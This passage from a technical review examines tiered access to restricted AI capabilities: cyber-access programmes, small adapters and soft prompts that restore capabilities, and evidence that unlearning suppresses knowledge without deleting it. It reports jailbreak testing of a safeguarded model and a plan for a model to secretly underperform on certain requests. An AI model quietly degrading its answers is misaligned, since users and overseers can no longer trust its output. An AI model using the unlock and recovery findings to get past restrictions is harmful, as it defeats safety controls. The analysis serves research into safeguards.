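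CCTU was the strictest test. Huang and Singh fixed the model, the scoring and the statistics in advance, then opened the 160 sealed problems once. The public model solved 24 and the private experts solved 23. The server's mask controlled access to the module perfectly throughout, but the module was of no use on those problems.

The LoRA did nearly as well as the private experts on ToolFailBench and ended training with a slightly lower held-out loss (0.555 against 0.573). The mask may put the private experts at a disadvantage because it takes the public experts in those two layers away from authorised users. With untrained private experts in their place, the model scored only 49.0% on ToolMind and 46.7% on ToolFailBench, so training has to recover the lost performance before it can add any.

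Huang and Singh tested one private pool at a time. A company with separate permissions for medicine and law would need several pools, and using them together for someone with both permissions might cause the interference that Jayaraman and colleagues found between adapters.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

El Feghali and colleagues describe current practice as relying on specialised model variants, monitors on inputs and outputs, and permissions on the company's interface. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded such systems during 2026, especially in cybersecurity.

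OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme in February, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used separate classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Both restrictions could obstruct honest work, since a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. The programme eased the restrictions for people who verified their identity, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

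In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and reserved the fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. Other approved customers got "versions of existing models with reduced friction around safeguards", which could mean the same weights with looser filters or weights with some further training.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, distinguishes two kinds of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further. OpenAI measured how often each version completes requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits.

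| | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model's own refusal training still blocked them. The further training removed most of those refusals but added less skill than one might infer from the jump to 95.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Sol did better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and on a harder exploitation benchmark under its standard limits. Much of what Daybreak Red unlocks therefore seems to be capability that refusal training had suppressed.

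OpenAI did not say in April or August whether a Cyber model is a complete second set of weights or an adapter attached to the general model. Its descriptions fit either, and customers could not tell which one they were using.

OpenAI restricted the next version more tightly. In November, its *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of the danger of more powerful cyberattacks. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that an organisation needs Daybreak Red access and a further approval, and that its requests must set an access field to "daybreak_red". The customer's own software fills in that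 field and anyone could copy the value, so OpenAI's server presumably checks that the request comes from an approved organisation.

### From Project Glasswing to verification programmes

Anthropic began by keeping a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Under Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, it gave the model to launch partners that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, by which time the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

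A week later, the company adopted the split between Fable and Mythos that it still uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have the same underlying weights. For cybersecurity, a probe checks Fable's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when an older model has answered instead. Anthropic lifts these safeguards for Mythos 5 users by changing settings on the server.

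Loosening filters makes it easy to offer several capability profiles, because every combination of filters can use the same weights with no extra training. In June, for example, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The company can also adjust the filters between releases. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

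A classifier has to recognise a forbidden request from its content, while the model already has the restricted capability. On a benchmark that asks a model to turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits, Anthropic found that Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If the capability had been in a separate module, the server could have withheld it from the first turn.

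Attackers can also try to disguise their requests. An outside bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing found no jailbreak that worked across most tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one that worked on single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one.

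Access through a company's server can also end for everyone at once. Anthropic suspended both models for a time after the June launch. It restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model, according to Anthropic's product page.

By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The cybersecurity programme also covers less powerful models, such as Opus 5.5. Help Net Security notes that business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. The product limits their use of the restricted model to this one defensive job.

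### What approved users receive

The table summarises what the companies have disclosed.

| Access | What approved users get | Added module? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trusted access, April | Existing models with looser safeguards | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | A further-trained model | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | The general model without system-level filters | None described |
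| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A model withheld from the public | None described |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and 5.2 | The public model's weights with safeguards lifted | None described |

The closest thing to a disclosed module was one that would restrict the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the first version of Fable 5's system card, in which Anthropic described a plan to make Fable less effective on requests to help build frontier language models. Anthropic would do this without telling the user, through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes LoRA and other adapters, so the plan could have included something close to Locket's refusal adapters, although Locket's refusals are visible. Anthropic did not disclose which method it used. Within two days,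 after researchers protested, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

### Removing the material for everyone

A developer can avoid deciding at serving time who gets the module by filtering the restricted material out of the training data. Both vetted defenders and attackers then lose whatever capabilities the filtering removes, and loosening safeguards on the server cannot restore them.

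Removing restricted material from the model itself suits a developer that intends to release the weights, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can delete a classifier or ignore a permission field. The developer could still train an adapter on the removed material and offer it to vetted defenders from its own servers, keeping the adapter out of the public download.

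## How small the module can be, compared with full training

An adapter that gives vetted defenders knowledge removed by data filtering has to store all the knowledge it adds. A module that only brings out what a model already knows can be far smaller, and recent experiments show how much smaller. These experiments improve ordinary models rather than unlock deliberately restricted ones, but they are still useful for judging modules that restore restricted capabilities because they compare modules of many sizes with full fine-tuning, which studies of restricted models rarely do.

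### A few randomly chosen weights

The simplest small module is a small, randomly chosen set of the model's own weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only those weights. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned copy, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. These counts are upper limits on what a task needs, since a better choice of weights might work with fewer.

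The researchers found that a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained weights and the share recovered. A logistic curve is S-shaped, so it rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The counts here span several orders of magnitude, which makes it natural to draw the curve against the logarithm of the count. It can then be written as

share recovered = 1 / (1 + (h/n)ᵏ)

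where n is the number of trained weights, h is the number that recovers half the gap, and k sets the steepness. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 weights recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and the curve gives 19% for 10 weights, 81% for 1,000 and 99.7% for a million. Past the midpoint, each tenfold increase in size buys less than the one before.

The same kind of curve fitted different tasks, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. In the researchers' simplified explanation, each trained weight helps to encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. Some of the early gain may instead come from learning the answer format, since a pretrained model can lose marks by not answering in the required form. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning a format produces an early improvement distinct from gaining a capability.

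### TinyLoRA

Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, an ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million weights for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, because its thin matrices have to be as long as the matrices they change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that removes this lower limit.

The method starts from a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix W into directions and ranks them by how strongly W stretches a vector along each. The r strongest directions together form the product UΣVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, keeps U, Σ and V fixed and trains only a small r × r matrix R that mixes those directions:

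W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ and trains only how much of each to use:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

The trained module is now the vector v, which has u numbers. Several matrices in the model can share the same v. Each matrix has its own U, Σ and V, so the shared numbers change each one differently. If the model has n layers with m adapted matrices each, and groups of g matrices share a vector, the number of trained weights is n × m × u / g. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so without sharing, the module needs at least 560 weights. If all 560 matrices share one number, the module has a single weight.

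Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. Training 13 weights (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. For a second experiment, Morris and colleagues took their baseline from an earlier study, which put the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K. Training 13 weights on a harder set of problems raised that score by only 3.6 points, to 91.8%, about the same as the 91.7% from full fine-tuning. The two baselines probably differ because of the prompt or the marking. If so, part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment came from learning to present answers properly.

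The second experiment also covered five harder maths tests. The table gives the average score on all six tests and the recovery fractions calculated from it, with the number of trained weights in brackets.

| | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Smallest module | A few hundred weights | About 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 0.29 (16) | 0.88 (504) | 0.93 (129,024) |
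| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.66 (13) | 0.95 (392) | 0.96 (100,352) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 0.29 (196) | 0.70 (392) | 0.80 (100,352) |

The fractions are approximate because some of the tests are small and the full fine-tuning scores also come from the earlier study. Even so, small modules recovered the least for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that gained most from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer trained weights to reach 95% of their best score. They suggest that training only a handful of weights may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights.

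### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer weights

When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce worked solutions, accuracy on GSM8K reached only 83% with 13 weights and 84% with 120. This supervised training worked best with at least a million weights. They estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance.

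Their explanation is that supervised training makes the model absorb more information than reinforcement learning does. A worked solution contains useful reasoning along with the writer's wording and layout. The loss penalises the model for every part it fails to predict, so a small module uses up capacity on details that don't affect the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the only feedback is whether each one is correct. Four attempts at a problem therefore yield at most four bits of useful information. Other features of the attempts vary independently of the reward, and their effects tend to cancel out as training continues.

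This is a hypothesis, and the comparison changes more than the amount of information. The supervised model also learned from solutions it had not written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on its own output might behave differently. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training a LoRA to imitate the output probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Training on 100 problems was enough to match that model's accuracy on two maths tests, for all four pairs of models tested. The LoRAs had 0.27% to 0.49% as many weights as the base model, so the result doesn't show whether imitation can work with 13 weights.

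There is other evidence that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a project that used reinforcement learning with LoRA to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-weight model for about $9.

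Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already know how to solve the problems, so that training only has to change its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. That would explain why so few weights are enough, but the result would then be weak evidence about subjects the model has never learned.

### Repeating the experiment on other models

The strongest results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen generally needs about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improves with fewer than five trained weights. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave it with less to learn.

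*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten models from four families. Reinforcement learning with up to four trained weights improved Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, gained 6.9 points on the MATH-500 test with four weights and 16.9 points with 256. A LoRA with 81 million weights gained 28.5 points, so the two smaller modules achieved 24% and 59% of the LoRA's gain.

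The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the 13-weight result, gained little from modules of any size. Even the LoRA added only 2.9 points. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed 4,096 on GSM8K. If much of the benefit comes from writing longer solutions, the lower limit would have hidden some of it.

Kulkarni and colleagues could also search for good values without computing gradients, because there were so few weights to set. Their program tries a set of values, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. With four weights on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this method raised the gain to 10.3 points. It used about 30% of the computation of reinforcement learning, and no more memory than running the model. Its advantage faded at eight weights and above.

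Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the recipient of a 26-byte file needs the base model, the same random matrices and exactly the same U, Σ and V, which different hardware may compute slightly differently. They therefore save these matrices with each adapter, which makes the file much larger than the trained numbers alone.

If one tiny module is too limited, a developer can train several in sequence. *BoostLoRA* (2026) describes training each new TinyLoRA on the problems the model still gets wrong. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model reached 89.1% this way, compared with 87.2% for the best single TinyLoRA and 87.0% for full fine-tuning.

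Nearly all this work concerns mathematics. One exception is *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which uses TinyLoRA to change how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. This, too, changes the style of something the robot can already do.

### What a small module cannot hold

A module cannot store more information than its weights can hold. Thirteen 16-bit weights hold at most 208 bits. El Feghali and colleagues hid the biographies of 400 invented people in a tiered model. If each person had one of 1,024 equally likely salaries, each salary would take 10 bits to record, and all 400 would take 4,000 bits. No training method could fit that list into 13 weights, however well the same module improved the model's maths.

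Whole models have a similar limit. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* reports an experiment in which the maximum number of bits a model memorised rose linearly with its number of weights. A key that supplies a large body of facts, such as a company's documents, therefore has to grow with the amount of material.

LoRA has far more capacity than TinyLoRA but eventually reaches the same kind of limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), reprinted in *Does LoRA Fine-Tuning Help AI Models Forget Less?* (2025), found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on programming and maths but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

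According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a later work quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2025), LoRA does fall behind when training resembles pretraining and the dataset exceeds what the LoRA can store, but it has enough capacity for the smaller datasets that developers typically use after pretraining.

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, compared LoRAs of different ranks with full fine-tuning on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples. Most ranks kept up with full fine-tuning throughout, but the smallest, ranks 1 and 4, began to fall behind at 30,000 examples. A rank-1 key could therefore look adequate in a test on a small dataset but fail after longer training on more material.

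*Bits That Count* proposes a way to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. It estimates the maximum amount of predictive information that training can compress into a given number of weights. Bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, so the module can be much smaller before it reaches this limit.

Some of LoRA's apparent failures come from poorly chosen settings. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* says that LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and that people often keep the old rate by mistake. It also advises applying LoRA to every weight matrix, because a LoRA confined to the attention blocks does worse even when a higher rank gives it as many weights.

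LoRA and full fine-tuning can also reach equal scores by changing a model in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A key that matches full fine-tuning on one test might therefore behave differently on others.

A small module reduces training computation much less than it reduces storage. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, LoRA uses about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning.

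### Soft prompts on small models

How well a soft prompt works depends heavily on the size of the model. Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on the T5 family of language models, using eight language-understanding tasks. At 11 billion weights, a model with a soft prompt matched a fully fine-tuned one, but smaller models lagged behind. The largest model did well even with a prompt of one vector, while most of the others needed more. Increasing the prompt beyond 20 vectors brought only marginal gains at every model size.

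The training setup also mattered more for smaller models. T5's original pretraining taught it to fill in gaps marked by special symbols, and this behaviour was hard to override with a soft prompt. On many tasks, the middle-sized models never learned to produce one of the permitted answers and scored zero. Further pretraining on ordinary text largely fixed this, so a developer who wants to use soft prompts as keys on a small model may have to do this extra pretraining first.

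*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests short prompts on a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both images and text. The task was to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs and industrial scans. The researchers trained a prompt of one to three vectors for each of 20 datasets, with ten labelled examples per class or dataset. The average rose from 10.8 to 14.2 on a standard detection score that runs from 0 to 100.

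The best of six LoRAs also scored 14.2, but it had 174.6 million weights, while the prompts averaged 7,168 numbers. A prompt took up 18 to 50 kilobytes on disk, and the LoRA 666 megabytes. The LoRA also reduced the model's score on unrelated questions about images by 35%. The prompt doesn't cause this loss because the server leaves it out for such questions, though a server could also detach a LoRA for them.

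Small choices affected how well the prompts worked. Placing the vectors between the image and the text worked better than placing them at the front, their usual position in language models. On one dataset, a prompt of eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. Results also varied by 20% to 28% between training runs, so the tie with LoRA is approximate.

Neither method helped on medical images. The prompt scored 0.0 and the best LoRA 0.7, while a specialist detector fine-tuned on the same examples scored 35.3. The researchers conclude that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge. The LoRA could have stored much more, so its size was probably not the obstacle.

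A soft prompt can also interfere with a skill the model already has. In the same study, a robot model opened a drawer in 30.0% of attempts before any further training. A fully trained soft prompt lowered this success rate to 21.7%, while LoRAs raised it to between 66.7% and 78.3%. Stopping the prompt's training early raised the rate to 45.0%. The researchers think the prompt shifts the model's behaviour everywhere at once, whereas a LoRA can make corrections at each layer and leave the rest of the skill in place.

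### Moving a soft prompt to a newer model

Developers replace their models often, so it matters whether a key works on the next version. The same study loaded the prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining them. The newer model averaged 9.9 with no prompt and 10.7 with the old one. On the original model, the prompts chosen for this test had scored 14.7. The share that survived the change is therefore

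(10.7 − 9.9) / (14.7 − 9.9) = 0.17

With the old prompt, the model improved by an average of 2.9 points on 13 datasets and got worse by an average of 3.1 on the other seven, so the overall average gain is small. The researchers also used the test data to choose the prompts, so 14.7 is probably slightly too high.

Translating the prompt into words did not help it transfer to the newer model. The researchers used the original model, with the prompt in place, to describe the objects in the training images, then condensed those descriptions into a written instruction. On the newer model, the prompt's vectors outperformed the written instruction on 18 of the 20 datasets.

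A developer who changes the base model should therefore expect to retrain its soft prompts. If keys to locked models transfer equally badly, a leaked soft prompt would also lose most of its value once the developer retired the old version, although it would still work for anyone who had kept a copy of that version.

### The keys compared

The table combines these results with recovery fractions from earlier sections. Shares in different rows are comparable only if the reference models and tests are similar. For example, GRAM's share is based on how well a model predicts text, while TinyLoRA's is based on maths scores. The sizes are for what the developer adds or supplies, which can be much smaller than the capability it gives access to.

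| Key or module | Size | Reference model | Share recovered | Deliberately restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password for a text classifier | 10 words | Normal training without the lock | 0.87 | Yes |
| Input adapter for the same classifier | About 99,000 weights | Normal training without the lock | 0.98 | Yes |
| SudoLM key, invented authors | 10 tokens | Fine-tuned copy without the lock | 0.98–0.99 | Yes |
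| GRAM module | 49.2 million weights | Model trained on all the data | 0.92 | Yes |
| LoRA in the GRAM comparison | About 49 million weights | Model trained on all the data | 0.96 | Yes |
| Permutation key, Spanish | 5.85 KiB | Same weights trained without swaps | Close to 1 | Yes |
| AdaLoc key, image classifier | 5% of the weights | Full fine-tuning | 0.96–1.02 | Yes |
| Randomly chosen weights | 10–100 weights | Full fine-tuning | Up to 0.50 | No |
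| Randomly chosen weights | Thousands to tens of thousands | Full fine-tuning | 0.95 | No |
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 weights (26 bytes) | Full fine-tuning | 0.66 | No |
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 392 weights | Full fine-tuning | 0.95 | No |
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 256 weights | LoRA with 81 million weights | 0.59 | No |
| Soft prompt, object detection | 7,168 numbers on average | Best of six LoRAs | 1.0 | No |
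| Soft prompt moved to a newer model | 1–3 vectors per dataset | Same prompt on its original model | 0.17 | No |

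## What recovery shows about storage and unlearning

A key cannot supply more information than it contains. The 13 weights that improved Qwen's maths in Morris and colleagues' experiments take up 26 bytes. Solving word problems requires vocabulary, arithmetic and a lot of everyday knowledge, which could not all fit in 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of it.

The argument is most rigorous for facts. Suppose a key lets a locked model answer 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and the answers follow no pattern. Each answer takes 2 bits to record, so a 208-bit key could store at most 104 answers. The other 896 must have come from the model, since guessing would get only about 224 of them right.

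The argument is incomplete for skills, because some skills can be explained briefly to anyone who already has the component skills. A person who can add and multiply single digits can learn long multiplication from a few lines of instructions. Similarly, a tiny key might complete a skill whose parts the model had but had never combined. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model had most of the skill than all of it.

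The key's size must also include everything the developer chose with the restricted domain in mind. TinyLoRA meets this condition because its fixed matrices are either random or calculated from the model's own weights. A short password that made a server load a large adapter would not meet it, because the password's size leaves out the adapter.

Recovery with a large module is much weaker evidence of where the knowledge was stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, one of GRAM's modules, with 49.2 million weights, could hold about 98 million bits, or 12 megabytes. It was trained on a domain with about 40 million tokens of text, so it has room for roughly 2.5 bits per token. The module's success is consistent with it containing much of what is specific to virology, but also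 with it activating knowledge stored elsewhere in the model and leaving much of its own capacity unused.

### Where the key sits

The position of a key, whatever its size, does not show where the capability is stored. A ten-word password that unlocks virology knowledge does not contain that knowledge, and the capability an adapter restores is not necessarily stored in the layers where the adapter is applied.

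In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models that show why this is a mistake. They took 1,200 fictional people, with personal details such as phone numbers, from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's 5% of the eligible weights, which the researchers picked at random. The last two transformer blocks were not eligible, so they stored none of the personal details.

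Pretrained models are poor at answering direct questions about such details, so the researchers trained a LoRA on questions and answers about 150 of the people. The models could then answer questions about others as well. This LoRA is entirely in the last two blocks, while the facts it helps the models give are in earlier ones.

GRAM's training gives a better reason to think that its modules contain the capability. The developer kept half of the restricted batches from changing the core, and the core alone does about as badly in the restricted domains as a model trained on filtered data. Without that comparison, the module's success would be little evidence of what it stores.

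### Excess description length

An oversized key is hard to interpret because its capacity is only an upper limit on what it contributes. Excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures how much predictive information training actually absorbed:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss, in bits, on the answer to example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples from the same source. In the exchange between Alice and Bob, the sum is the number of bits Alice sends, and n · L is the number she would send for n new answers using the final model.

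Suppose Alice sends four answers that take 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits, 12 in total. With the final model, each new answer takes 1 bit, so four would take 4 bits. The model has therefore absorbed 12 − 4 = 8 bits during training.

If Alice sends four more answers at 1 bit each, the total becomes 16 bits and the final model's share becomes 8, so the excess is still 8 bits, but the excess per example halves from 2 bits to 1. Donoway and colleagues associate this decline with eliciting a capability the model already has, where the first examples show the model what to do and later ones add little.

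Teaching can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the first four answers take 8 bits each, the next four take 7, 6, 5 and 4, and a ninth would take 3. After four answers, the excess is 32 − 4 × 7 = 4 bits, or 1 per example. After eight, it is 54 − 8 × 3 = 30 bits, or 3.75 per example. Here the model has to learn several parts of the subject before they help it with new questions.

Random answers provide a check on the measure. If the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are chosen at random, each takes about 2 bits to encode at the start of training, and an unseen answer still takes 2 bits at the end. The excess is therefore zero, even if the model memorises every answer it trained on.

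One example can be enough when the only uncertainty is which of the model's skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single sample answer shows which kind of reply the task requires.

The measure depends on the training method, so comparisons between models need to use the same one. Because learning the answer format also counts as absorbed information, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A large value shows that predictions improved but not how the model improved them. The theory so far covers only supervised training, so it does not apply directly to the 13-weight result, which came from reinforcement learning.

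### How eliciting and teaching differ

The follow-up, *Bits That Count* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), tests these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had a capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large share of its best performance.

The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues taught a model multiplication before training it on a related task. This preparation made the training behave like eliciting rather than teaching, and it reduced the amount of information involved by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled the model's earlier knowledge, they could attribute the difference to that knowledge and not to the task.

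Donoway and colleagues also found that small adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning once the information absorbed per trained weight passes a certain level. This level was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits when training elicited a capability the model already had, and more than 1 bit when training taught a new one. For an adapter with 65,536 weights, that is roughly 660 to 6,600 bits for eliciting a capability and more than 65,000 for teaching one. They have no theory that predicts the exact levels.

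### The same module on a model that never saw the domain

A module that restores a restricted capability may draw on knowledge the locked model still stores, or it may have learned the capability during its own training. To find out which, the developer should train the same module in the same way on a control model that is similar but never saw the restricted domain. If the module works only on the model that saw the domain, that model supplied something the control lacked. If it works equally well on both, the module can teach the capability by itself, and its success on the locked model is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

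Roland and colleagues' comparison of GRAM with LoRA includes half of this control. They added LoRAs to a model trained only on general text, and the LoRAs still recovered 0.96 of the gap in the restricted domains. A module of about 49 million weights can therefore supply most of the domain capability that the loss measures, even when the base model was not trained on text from that domain.

The 13-weight result has no such control, because every model in that experiment was exposed to mathematics during pretraining. Filtering mathematics out of a large web collection would be difficult, and training a new model on the rest would be expensive. Without that experiment, the conclusion has to rely on the argument from size, which is strong enough for a broad skill because the 13 weights hold only 208 bits.

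The control is much easier to run with invented facts, because no existing model has been trained on them. This is one reason so many unlearning experiments use fictitious people.

### Whether training changes knowledge or access

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) examined the internals of models trained on tasks whose rules the researchers had written. Fine-tuning generally made small, localised changes that barely altered the capabilities from pretraining. The paper concludes that deleting an unsafe capability would need something other than fine-tuning.

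*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reached a similar result for facts in a larger model. It used causal tracing to compare the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each model on pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as cities, and copied internal vectors from one run into the other to see which ones carried the relevant information. The two versions stored the facts in almost exactly the same places.

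However, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that later training can change which parts of a model matter most for a skill. Skills that depend on attention blocks, such as continuing a repeated pattern, moved readily. Factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP blocks, tended to stay where it was while its content changed. A developer who mapped a dangerous skill before instruction training could therefore find the map out of date afterwards.

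Unlearning is meant to change a model more than ordinary fine-tuning does, but it can achieve good results at the output without doing so. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains why mathematically. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes internal vectors, and a decoder, which turns them into words. An insensitive decoder can leave very little sensitive information in the output, but the amount in the internal vectors depends only on the backbone and can stay well above zero. Testing the output therefore cannot establish that the backbone has lost any information.

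RMU, an unlearning method, does change the backbone. It trains the model to shift its internal vectors towards a fixed random direction when it processes text about the forgotten subject. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. In the paper's version, a random shift lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance, and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 55.9%.

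Replacing the random direction with one that represents truthfulness lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions almost as much, to 28.2%, and raised the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. Forgetting therefore doesn't require a particular direction, which would be surprising if the method worked by finding and erasing specific facts. Accuracy near chance is still consistent with either explanation.

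### Unlearning in networks that researchers can read

Nobody can check whether a large model stores a fact just by reading its weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to read this way. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula made of clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". The first-layer weights show which neurons detect which clause, so a clause can stand in for a piece of knowledge.

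They used three methods to remove one clause from each network. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method measures how the weights change when a network learns the clause better, then applies the opposite change. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on everything except the clause. The table shows what happened in later training and how far each method moved the relevant weights, where 0 means no change in direction and 1 means no remaining resemblance.

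| | Change in weights | Median passes to relearn from examples of the clause | Runs that failed to recover it from other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 17% |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 17 | 100% |

All three networks had stopped recognising the clause, but gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the weights that encoded it. Training on unrelated clauses then often restored recognition. Kodama and colleagues found that this training moved the weights almost entirely along the line between their values after erasure and their original values. Random drift would not produce that pattern, so the training was reversing the erasure.

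The distilled network also relearned the clause from direct examples, in 17 passes. This is weak evidence that anything remained, because a clause is easy to teach and the published comparison doesn't include a network that never knew it. The network's failure to recover the clause from examples of other clauses is more informative.

Results from larger models are similar, although their weights are harder to read. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most suppressed the forgotten class at the output but left its representation in the middle layers. Boglioni and colleagues could check the weights directly because they had chosen where to store each person's details. They found that leading unlearning methods performed well when judged by the model's output but mostly missed the weights that held the facts, and attacks could recover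 those facts.

Deciding the location in advance avoids a circular test. If researchers use one method to guess where a model stores a fact, then score a second method against that guess, they learn only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier findings that an edit's success does not depend on whether it targets the weights such methods identify.

### Recovering facts by training on others

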